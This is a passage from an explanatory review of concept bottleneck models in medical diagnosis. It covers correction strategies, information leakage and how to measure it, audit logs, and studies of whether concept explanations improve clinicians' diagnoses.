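Lai and colleagues also repeated Verghese and colleagues' bird experiment. The penalty again made harmful orders much rarer, but the models trained with it had a higher loss both before and after correction. Part of the apparent improvement came from worse first predictions, which leave less room for a correction to make them worse. A hospital comparing two models should therefore look at the accuracy of the corrected diagnoses as well as how often corrections make a diagnosis worse.

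### Which concept to check first

A busy doctor may check only one or two concepts, so the order matters. The simplest rule is to start with the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, where the model is least sure. For Vandenhirtz and colleagues' model, this worked much better than a random order. But an uncertain concept is not worth checking if the diagnosis hardly depends on it. For the invented patient, the two considerations look like this:

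| Concept | Estimate | Probability of sepsis if absent | Probability of sepsis if present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Kidney dysfunction | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Circulatory failure | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Infection comes first because it is the least certain concept and the only one that could raise the probability above one half.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined these considerations with the cost of an answer:

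score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

The program requests the value of the concept with the highest score, enters it and recalculates the scores. The researchers tuned the weights α, β and γ on validation data. For chest X-rays, they consulted experts and set the cost of labelling a finding at 1 if it is very easy, 3 if it is moderately difficult and 10 if it is very difficult. For example, a non-expert can spot a fracture, but some other findings need a radiologist.

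Their measure of influence compares the current probability of the diagnosis with its average over the possible answers, so a possible rise and a possible fall can cancel out. For the invented patient's infection, the average is 0.396 and the current probability is 0.389, so the influence is less than 0.01, even though the answer would move the probability to either 0.21 or 0.84. The range between the two outcomes would be a better guide in a model like this one.

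The method still performed better than a fixed order on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. The size of the benefit is unclear, because the paper reports a gain of 5–10% after five answers in its summary but 20–25% in its results section. A competing method did slightly better on knee X-rays after the first few questions. The chest X-ray task was also a favourable test, because the model had to decide whether an X-ray was normal from 13 other labels, and an X-ray with no abnormal findings is normal more or less by definition.

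The type of concept also affects how much a few corrections help. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models with yes/no concepts improve slowly when only a few concepts are corrected, but become accurate once most are correct. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares models under a fixed limit on the number of corrections, which is closer to clinical use than assuming a doctor will check every concept.

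### When the clinician is wrong or unsure

The experiments above assume the person's answer is correct. But clinicians can misread films, and a positive blood culture can come from bacteria on the patient's skin. If the culture here were contaminated in this way, the doctor's correction would raise the probability from 0.39 to 0.84, causing a false alarm. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models which gain more from right corrections also tend to lose more from wrong ones.

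One remedy is to let the doctor enter a probability. If she suspects contamination and enters 0.8 for infection, the probability of sepsis becomes 0.74. But Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, found that existing models handled such answers badly. In their simulations on chest X-rays, corrections helped much less when the answers were uncertain. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

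They also asked 89 people recruited online to describe birds and say how sure they were. On average, the participants rated unlikely features too low and likely ones too high. Some of their answers turned a wrong identification into a right one, and others did the reverse. Clinicians may well be overconfident too, but the error rates do not carry over to a hospital because the participants were not clinicians judging familiar findings. The results could also change dramatically depending on which number the researchers substituted for an annotator's "probably".

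A model can also learn when to ask a human. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept an extra possible output that means "ask the human". Training rewards this output in cases where the human's recorded answer was right, and a fixed penalty discourages asking too often. The researchers simulated people who were right 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. When the penalty was close to zero, the model left every final decision to the human, which defeats the purpose of having a model. A hospital would also need past cases that contain both the clinicians' answers and the correct ones, and few hospitals collect these.

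### Correcting a model without a bottleneck

Many hospitals use ordinary "black-box" networks with no concepts to edit. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a way to correct these as well. They first train a probe, as in the 2020 knee study, to estimate the findings from the network's internal activity, z. When a clinician supplies corrected findings c′, the program searches for new activity z′ that minimises

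λ × (mismatch between the probe's findings and c′) + (distance between z′ and z)

The program searches for the smallest change to the network's internal representation that would make the probe's output match the clinician's judgment. The rest of the network then computes a diagnosis from the changed representation, z′.

On chest X-rays, the probe could estimate the findings to some extent from an unmodified network's activity, but changing that activity to match the true findings did not improve the diagnosis, probably because the network relied on other features. Laguna and colleagues then retrained the later layers to give the right diagnosis from edited activity. After retraining, corrections improved the diagnosis, and the network outperformed a concept bottleneck model. Even without corrections, the retrained network's AUC was 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and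 0.765 for the bottleneck model.

This option is useful when a hospital has few concept labels, but it allows only a partial audit. The doctor can change a finding and see the new diagnosis. However, she has no weights to inspect, and the diagnosis still depends on activity that the findings do not describe.

### How long an audit takes and what to record

The time needed depends mainly on the number of concepts. Assuming ten seconds per check, the ten knee findings would take under two minutes and ShifaMind's 160 concepts would take about 27 minutes. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) arranges concepts in nested groups, with the most informative first. It proves that the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number of checks. Whether this saves time on a ward is unknown. Chauhan and colleagues assumed their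 costs and ran no trial with people, and Lai and colleagues did not consider cost.

An audit log, a permanent record of each check, would make it possible to measure the time and to learn from the corrections. For the invented patient, it might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | 2.3 |
| Inputs | Pressure 62 at 14:05; lactate 3.8 from 09:40, carried forward; creatinine 2.1 from 06:15, carried forward |
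| Original estimates | Circulatory failure 0.9, kidney dysfunction 0.8, infection 0.3 |
| Correction | Infection from 0.3 to 1 at 14:20, by the doctor on duty |
| Reason | Positive blood culture |
| Checked and accepted | Kidney dysfunction |
| Not checked | Circulatory failure |
| Moved automatically | None |
| Probability of sepsis | 0.39 before, 0.84 after |
| Time spent | 40 seconds |
| Doctor's decision | Start antibiotics |
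| Confirmed diagnosis | To be added later |

The log needs to distinguish concepts the doctor accepted from those she never looked at. Otherwise, an unedited estimate could mean either, and nobody could calculate how often the estimates are wrong. The log also needs to keep the original values, because keeping only the corrected ones would make the model look better than it was.

Over many patients, the log can reveal faults that no single audit would. If doctors raise "infection" in most patients with a positive culture, the model probably needs culture results as an input. The confirmed diagnosis helps to show whether the corrections were right, which is especially important if the hospital plans to reuse them. The system in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* stores past corrections and applies them to similar new cases, so one doctor's mistake could affect patients she has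 never seen.

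## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A doctor who checks or corrects "kidney dysfunction: 0.8" assumes that the number describes only the patient's kidneys. But the estimate can leak other information, even when the concept predictor is highly accurate. If the label predictor uses this information, the diagnosis improves for a reason the doctor cannot see.

### A kidney score that also encodes the ward

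Suppose a model predicts sepsis from a single concept, kidney dysfunction. Half of its 400 patients are in intensive care and half are on a general ward. Staff test creatinine several times a day in intensive care and once a day on the general ward, so the concept predictor can infer the ward from the number of tests. Its estimates of kidney dysfunction are slightly higher for patients in intensive care.

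| Kidney dysfunction | Ward | Estimate | Patients | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | General | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| No | Intensive care | 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
| Yes | General | 0.7 | 100 | 40 |
| Yes | Intensive care | 0.9 | 100 | 80 |

The concept looks faultless because its accuracy and AUC are both perfect. Every patient with kidney dysfunction scores above 0.5, and every patient without it scores below.

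A label predictor that received only the true yes or no for kidney dysfunction would do best by diagnosing sepsis in everyone who has it. It would be right for 280 patients, or 70%. A label predictor that receives the estimates can diagnose sepsis only when the estimate is 0.9, which is right for 300 patients, or 75%. It gains the extra five percentage points because the estimates also carry information about the ward. A doctor comparing a patient at 0.9 with one at 0.7 would think the first had worse kidneys, but the two patients differ only in where they are being treated.

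Leakage also spoils corrections. A general-ward patient with a kidney-failure estimate of 0.7 has a 40% risk of sepsis. The doctor reads the chart, agrees that the kidneys are failing and enters 1. The label predictor has learned to associate values near 1 with an 80% risk, so the predicted risk roughly doubles, although the doctor only confirmed the model's estimate.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses two kinds of leakage in terms of mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. A concept estimate ĉᵢ leaks information about the diagnosis y if it carries more information about y than the true concept cᵢ does:

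I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

It leaks information about another concept cⱼ if

I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

In the example, the uncertainty about sepsis is 0.97 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing the true concept removes 0.12 bits and knowing the estimate removes 0.21, so the first condition holds. If infections are also more common in intensive care, the second holds too, because the kidney estimate reveals the patient's ward, which is related to the chance of infection.

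Both conditions compare the estimate with the recorded label, which can differ from what the name means. If an estimate of 0.9 reflected severe kidney failure and 0.7 mild failure, most doctors would accept the difference as part of "kidney dysfunction", but it would still count as leakage because the label is only yes or no. Labelling mistakes can have a similar effect, since an estimate that detects cases the reviewers missed can carry more information about the diagnosis than their labels do. *Measuring What Matters* lists noisy labels as a problem in the skin dataset SkinCon and the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert. The conditions can also miss a real problem. The true value of the concept "ARDS" in Narain and colleagues' model already gives away the diagnosis, so the concept could meet neither condition.

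### The first warnings

Researchers reported leakage soon after the 2020 paper. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used heatmaps to see which parts of an image affected each concept. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, they found that a concept predictor could be accurate even when it relied on features that don't belong to the concept. Their remedy was to train the two stages independently and use yes/no concepts.

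Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a label predictor can exploit extra information in soft concepts. They also found weaker leakage in yes/no concepts, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025). A yes/no answer has no decimals that could encode the patient's ward, but its errors can still carry that information if, for example, the model wrongly answers "yes" mostly in intensive care.

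*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi et al., 2022) describes a model that predicts yes/no concepts in sequence, using the earlier ones to help predict each new one, and adds a side channel for information the concepts omit. This changed the aim from blocking the extra information to keeping it separate from the named findings.

Sequential training does not solve the problem, even though it finishes training the concept predictor before using the diagnosis. The kidney estimates may differ between wards only because the wards test differently, and a label predictor trained on them can learn to use that difference.

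### How to measure leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned both kinds of leakage into scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for one concept is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. For the kidney example it is (0.210 − 0.125) / 0.971, or 0.09. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts, asking whether two estimates are more closely related than the two true findings are.

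Parisini and colleagues tested the scores against independent evidence of leakage. They replaced every estimated concept with its true value and measured how far the model's accuracy then fell short of that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. A model that depends on leaked information does badly on this test, because the true values do not contain it. They trained models on artificial datasets, bird photographs and 6,498 images of skin lesions, and the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest on the skin lesions, the only medical data, where CTL explained about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall between models. An older leakage score had a correlation of −0.06 there, so CTL is a clear improvement, but it is still far from precise.

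The same experiments show how little concept accuracy reveals. The table compares pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy.

| Artificial dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Final accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Less leaky | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Table of numbers | More leaky | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Flat shapes | Less leaky | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
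| Flat shapes | More leaky | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3D shapes | Less leaky | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D shapes | More leaky | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

Differences among patients who share the same true answer do not affect accuracy or AUC, and in the kidney example those differences reveal the ward.

Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage for all the concepts together:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

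To measure leakage, a developer trains one classifier to predict the diagnosis from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's estimates of them. If the second classifier's predictions are less uncertain, the estimates contain information about the diagnosis that the true concepts don't. The researchers tested this on artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage, and in nearly every setting the measured value fell as they reduced the leakage. XGBoost was the most reliable classifier, while random forests often produced negative values, which are impossible for a real amount of information. The method has not yet been shown to work on patient data.

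A third score comes from *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ranked the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, from weakest to strongest. They then predicted the answer from the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with true values and once with estimates. The score averages how much better the estimates predict the answer than the true values do, and runs from 0% to 100%.

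Models trained on human concept labels scored 18% on artificial shapes, 41% on celebrity faces and 10% on birds. The concept AUC on the shapes was 0.99, so nearly perfect concepts leaked here as well. On the faces, the concept estimates kept their advantage even when the classifier received all 39 concepts, so they contained information beyond those 39.

Debole and colleagues also tested models whose concept labels came from vision-language models. Their leakage scores ranged from 1% to 99%, with no consistent pattern across datasets. A low score could reflect a weak model. One scored 6% on the shapes, but its final predictions were close to guessing, so there was little useful information to leak.

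### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues changed one design choice at a time to find what causes leakage. Leakage increased when training put little weight on the concepts (a small λ) and when the label predictor received logits instead of probabilities. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it from soft models, and very high values sometimes increased it again. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

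The fourth cause is a label predictor that is too simple for the task, which increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. This is awkward for medicine because the simplest label predictor, a weighted sum, is also the easiest to check. The invented three-concept sepsis model has this problem, since a weighted sum cannot make organ failure count only when there is an infection. Joint training could work around this limit by lowering the "kidney dysfunction" estimate in patients without an infection. The weights would still look sensible, but the kidney estimate would also reflect whether the patient has an infection.

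### The dilemma of an incomplete concept set

A concept set is incomplete if the raw data x would still help to predict the diagnosis after someone had supplied every true concept:

I(y; x | c) > 0

Verghese and colleagues use a broader definition, H(y | c) > 0, under which any remaining uncertainty about y makes the concept set incomplete. The narrower definition is more useful in medicine, because some of the uncertainty about a patient's future is due to chance, and adding more findings would not remove it.

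Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy of the tumour. Its concepts describe the tumour's appearance under the microscope, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other organs. If the model detects signs of spread, training can encode them in a concept such as "tumour grade". A doctor who then corrects the grade also changes the model's hidden estimate of spread.

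A strict bottleneck avoids this but loses accuracy. On the skin lesions, a label predictor given the true values of all 18 findings was 99.9% accurate. With eight findings removed, accuracy fell to 84.0%, and training could not recover information that the remaining ten did not contain. In Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment, an independently trained model with 22 of the usual 112 concepts identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3%.

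Concept embeddings recover accuracy in another way. They represent each concept by a list of numbers, often 16, instead of one. The network computes two lists from the patient's data, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the estimated probability p:

v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

With three concepts, the doctor sees three probabilities, while the label predictor receives 48 numbers. If she sets "kidney dysfunction" to 1, the model uses v⁺ alone for that concept. But the model computed v⁺ from this patient's data, which means it can still encode the ward.

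Parisini and colleagues found that these models depend heavily on such extra information. They cite an earlier bird experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged, which would be surprising if the predictions depended mainly on the named concepts. In their own tests, putting more emphasis on the concepts during training increased the information the lists carried about other concepts, the opposite of what happens in ordinary models. Embedding models can also respond well to corrections while leaking heavily, so a good correction curve does not show that their concepts are faithful.

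*Measuring What Matters* warns that nobody knows whether the concept sets in the usual datasets are complete. Designers can also restrict which concepts affect which answers. The model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses connections its designers permit, with an optional side channel that training discourages it from overusing. These restrictions can stop "kidney dysfunction" from influencing an unrelated diagnosis. They seem less able to stop the kidney estimate from encoding which ward the patient is in, because that information travels along a permitted connection.

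### The defence of "benign leakage"

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The premise is that real concept sets are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can list in advance every finding a future task will need. This is plausible in medicine, since even the ten knee findings could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees.

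The paper's next premise is that users will not accept a large loss of accuracy in return for readable concepts, and it cites two user studies in support. The label predictor must therefore receive information that the true concepts lack, which is leakage by definition. Developers can instead add the missing finding to the concept list under its own name. If the ward matters, for example, the model can display "intensive care: yes". But this only works when someone knows what is missing and can label it.

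The most contested premise is that leakage can be harmless. The paper calls it benign when two conditions hold. The first is sufficiency, which means that the side channel r contains everything useful that the concepts omit:

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

The second is localisation, which means that the information a concept contributes to the diagnosis must be in the part of the model that a correction changes, not spread through the side channel.

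To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third training loss, which measures the error in the diagnosis after the program replaces every concept with its true value. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss achieves sufficiency. The argument for localisation relies on a hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true value of "kidney dysfunction" always appears in the same place during training, reading it there is simpler than rebuilding it from the side channel.

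The bird results support this. The model with 500 unnamed numbers had a concept AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the strict model, and its accuracy rose when the program corrected its concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights were the same in both models, about as many as for two strict models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same. Further experiments on animals, scenes and everyday objects showed similar effects on corrections, but none used medical data.

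### Does benign leakage make corrections safe?

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that the two conditions do not guarantee that correcting a concept to its true value helps. A clinical version of their counterexample uses a severity score with 1 point for kidney dysfunction and 3 points for being in intensive care. The ward is not one of the model's concepts, and the side channel stores only whether the ward matches the kidney estimate, where "yes" matches intensive care and "no" matches the general ward. The kidney estimate and the side channel together reveal the ward.

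Suppose an intensive-care patient has healthy kidneys, so the correct score is 3, but the model wrongly estimates "yes" for kidney dysfunction. The side channel contains "match", so the label predictor infers intensive care and outputs 4. The doctor then corrects the concept to "no". The side channel still contains "match", so the label predictor now infers the general ward and outputs 0. The doctor's correction is accurate, but it increases the error from 1 to 3. The increase would be larger if intensive care were worth more points.

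The proof shows that meeting the two conditions is not enough to certify a model as safe, but it does not refute the whole defence. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the conditions cannot guarantee useful corrections, because the effect of a correction also depends on how the label predictor uses its inputs.

Trained models behaved better than the worst case. In Verghese and colleagues' experiments with bird data, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 in models trained without the extra loss term and lowered it by 0.0019 in models trained with it. So the proposed training helps a doctor who corrects everything. It helps less with the more usual one or two corrections, as the harmful correction orders described earlier showed. Harm also became more common as the concept set became less complete, which is the case the defence was meant to cover.

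### What a clinical audit needs

An auditor also has to explain why the model gave its answer, and the defence is weaker on this point. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete concept set cannot fully explain its predictions either. Such a model may indeed leave out something important about the patient's disease. But if its concepts are yes/no, a doctor can redo its calculation and see exactly which findings produced the answer, which she cannot do with 500 unnamed numbers.

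The comparison of weights shows that the largest weights belong mostly to the same named concepts, but this does not close the gap, because many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. If each of the 500 numbers added 0.01 to a logit, together they would add 5, more than any single concept in the invented sepsis model. The side-channel model was also 26 percentage points more accurate than the strict model with the same concepts, so information from outside the list must have changed many answers.

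Shortcut learning makes this more serious. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data without reliably indicating the disease, so it can fail elsewhere. In the kidney example, the ward predicts sepsis because of how one hospital places its patients. Suppose a second hospital has the same wards and testing habits, but on both wards sepsis affects 60% of patients with kidney dysfunction and 20% of the others. The leaky model would still diagnose sepsis only at a score of 0.9, and its accuracy would drop from 75% to 65%. A model using only the true concept would be 70% accurate at both hospitals. The leaky model's concept accuracy would remain perfect, so checking the concepts alone would miss the failure.

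Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general. This is partly fair, since strict bottlenecks can also fail in new settings, as Pang and colleagues' blood-cell models did on images from other laboratories. But with a yes/no kidney concept, the ward can affect the diagnosis only by making the kidney answer wrong, and a doctor can catch that error by checking the chart. With a side channel, the ward can affect the diagnosis even when every displayed concept is correct.

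No experiment here compares strict and leaky versions of the same clinical model at a new hospital, so the size of this risk is unknown. Benign leakage may be acceptable in a program that sorts old records, where someone can check its accuracy on a sample. If a bedside tool's safety depends on doctors checking the concepts, higher accuracy at the hospital where it was trained is not enough to justify the side channel.

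### Checks a developer can run

Most of these checks need a set of patients whose data played no part in training and whose concept labels are reliable.

Before a model is built, Parisini and colleagues recommend checking how well the true concepts predict the diagnosis, starting with a weighted sum and moving on to more flexible methods. If a flexible method does much better, the weighted sum is too simple for the task. If the flexible methods also do poorly, the concept set is probably incomplete. An end-to-end network trained on the raw data shows how much accuracy is available in total. If no further concepts can be labelled, the researchers conclude that the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model with that dataset.

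The best accuracy from true concepts is then the ceiling. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as any accuracy above it, which is five points in the kidney example (75% minus 70%). A model without a side channel should not exceed the ceiling. A model below it can still have leakage, because errors in some concepts can hide leakage in others.

CTL and ICL can show which concepts leak, and the two-classifier method of Makonnen and colleagues estimates the total leakage. All three measures are estimates, so a developer should repeat them on different samples of patients. A cruder test is to predict the diagnosis using only the model's estimates of concepts that should be irrelevant to it. If these estimates predict the diagnosis better than the concepts' true values do, they contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

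Next, the developer can replace the estimates with true values, first a few at a time in different orders and then all at once. In an ordinary bottleneck model, a drop in accuracy after replacing them all is strong evidence of leakage, but an improvement does not rule leakage out.

A useful test for a model with a side channel is to give each patient the side-channel values of another patient, chosen at random, and count how many diagnoses change. The same test on the concepts shows whether they affect the diagnosis. In Ali and colleagues' lung model, they hardly did. The developer should also report the accuracy of a version without the side channel, so that a hospital can see what the unnamed information adds.

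The last check tests for specific shortcuts. Among patients with the same true concept value, the developer tries to predict the ward, the scanner or the hospital from the concept estimate. In the kidney example the prediction is always correct, since a patient with kidney dysfunction and an estimate of 0.9 is always in intensive care. The check can only find shortcuts that someone thought to look for. If the estimate predicts the ward, the developer can remove the number of creatinine tests from the inputs and repeat the check. If the ward should inform the diagnosis, the developer can instead add it to the concept list under its own name.

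## Do concept explanations help clinicians diagnose better?

Even accurately named concepts benefit patients only if they help doctors make better decisions. Very few studies have tested this with clinicians. In two of them, adding concepts to an AI system's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by about one percentage point in one study and three in the other, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. The concepts had a much stronger effect on clinicians' trust.

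### Why more trust need not mean better diagnoses

Studies that call an explanation "helpful" may mean that doctors liked it, that they trusted the model more after seeing it, that they got better at accepting the model's correct diagnoses and rejecting its wrong ones, or that they diagnosed more patients correctly.

For a yes/no diagnosis, a simple formula connects reliance to accuracy:

doctor's accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

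Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor accepts 90% of its right diagnoses and 40% of its wrong ones. She is then right for 84 patients, counting the 72 right diagnoses she accepts and the 12 wrong ones she rejects. Suppose an explanation makes the model more convincing, so that she accepts 95% of the right diagnoses and 60% of the wrong ones. She is then right for 76 + 8 patients, which is still 84. She agrees with the model for 88 patients instead of 80 and would probably report more trust, but her diagnoses are no more accurate.

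A study can only show whether explanations help clinicians tell right suggestions from wrong ones if some of the model's suggestions are wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct, so someone who accepted every suggestion without thinking would have had a perfect score.

### What clinicians say they want

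Clinicians ask for transparency, but many will use a system they do not fully understand. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies. In one, researchers interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at an American hospital that already used AI to detect sepsis. These clinicians were generally willing to trust the system without fully understanding it, although some worried that relying on it too much would erode their skills. In a Swedish study of AI in radiology, interviewees linked trustworthiness to reliability and quality checks as well as transparency.

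*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation. An attribution explanation gives each measurement a score, as SHAP and LIME do. A counterfactual describes changes that would lower the predicted risk, such as a slower heart rate and higher blood pressure. A rule lists conditions that are enough to produce the prediction, such as a lactate above 1.4 together with a fast heart rate and rapid breathing.

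Thirty-nine nurses and physicians judged five synthetic patients, all of whom the model had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They rated their agreement that each explanation had increased their trust on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 0.54 for attribution, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attribution also scored highest for understanding the model. When the participants rated each type in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically clear. Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the most important factors, and 18 wanted more than one type of explanation. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, but nurses did not.

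These ratings measure what clinicians value, but Brown and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy or test concepts. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so there were no false alarms to catch. A short list of concepts and their contributions resembles the attribution that clinicians preferred, which is mildly encouraging. However, attribution scores refer to measurements that a nurse can look up, whereas a concept such as "circulatory failure" is itself an estimate.

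Clinicians may find an explanation helpful without relying on the model any differently. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy on their own, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and an explanation. Adding the explanation did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it. Their confidence rose, but for those who had not found the explanations helpful, this may have been because they were doing the task for the third time.

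### Two studies of melanoma diagnosis

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a concept bottleneck model with 116 clinicians. The model looks for findings such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two that are typical of the disease. The clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and findings, which were also outlined on the image.

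The clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw its findings. The second increase could be due to chance. But seeing the findings raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. Their agreement with the model rose from 77.1% to 79.5% of cases. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%, although this increase could also be due to chance. This resembles the invented example, in which the doctor accepts more of the model's diagnoses, right or wrong, and her accuracy stays the same.

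Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining the skin through a special magnifier) gained slightly more from the findings. Those who rarely used it had done best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when they saw the findings. This makes sense, since a finding such as "grey patterns" is only useful to someone who can recognise it. Even experts often disagree about findings, though. On a scale where 1 means two lists of findings are identical, the average overlap was 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image and 0.27 between a clinician and the model. A dermatologist who checks the model's list will therefore often disagree with it, and the disagreement is only weak evidence that the model is wrong.

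The accuracy gain was clearer in a later study by some of the same researchers. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images with the AI's diagnosis alone and, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. This time the screen showed only the finding for which the model's confidence was highest. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half a correct diagnosis per 16 images. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with the explanation, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

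Practice may account for part of that gain, because all the dermatologists saw the images with the plain AI first. People can get better at a task even if, as the researchers argue, doctors rarely remember medical images. Giving half the dermatologists the explanations first would have been a fairer design.

The 2025 model was also no longer a strict bottleneck. Only some of the training images had labelled findings, so the researchers added a separate output that learned the diagnosis from all the images. The model therefore estimated the findings and the diagnosis in parallel, like a multi-task network, and changing a finding would not change the diagnosis. Because the best evidence that readable findings help dermatologists comes from this model, it supports displaying findings but does not show that doctors benefit when the diagnosis depends on them.

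Eye-tracking suggests that the explanations took effort to use. With explanations, the average number of fixations (pauses in gaze) per image rose from 14.2 to 16.7 when dermatologists agreed with the AI, and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed. Some of the increase may be because there was more on the screen to look at.

### When people correct the concepts themselves

In simulations, a program replaces the model's estimated concepts with their true values, and this usually improves the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology made the corrections instead. Each doctor diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, and could adjust 22 concepts with sliders. The model was right on 70% of the images.

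The seven doctors who corrected the model's concepts were about as accurate as the five who did not (78.6% and 78.0%). Only 14 of the 93 corrections changed the model's diagnosis. About half seem to have been experiments, in which a doctor moved a slider to see what would happen. The corrected concepts were generally at least as accurate as the originals, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not weigh the concepts as the doctors did.

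The paper also suggests that corrections helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 66% of the images where they made corrections, which is close to the model's accuracy, and on 82% of the others. It seems more likely that they made corrections because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't show that the doctors agreed when the model was right. With only twelve doctors, the study can't rule out a useful benefit, and it had no group that worked without AI or saw only the diagnosis.

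The same paper reports a test of 104 people, mostly university staff and students, on the card game Blackjack. Those who saw concepts such as the total of their cards played more accurately than those who saw only a suggested move. Correcting concepts did not clearly improve their play further.

The largest experiment on corrections also used lay people. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to identify fraudulent emails and 342 others to distinguish two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. Participants worked either without the model, with its answer, with its answer and six concepts, or with six concepts that they could correct.

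This table compares their results with those of the doctors. The figures for the two melanoma studies are balanced accuracy.

| Study | Participants | Alone | With the AI's answer | With concepts too | With correctable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | Not tested |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% | Not tested |
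| Furby and colleagues, skin | 12 doctors | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 78.3% |
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 363 lay people | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Bogani and colleagues, birds | 342 lay people | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

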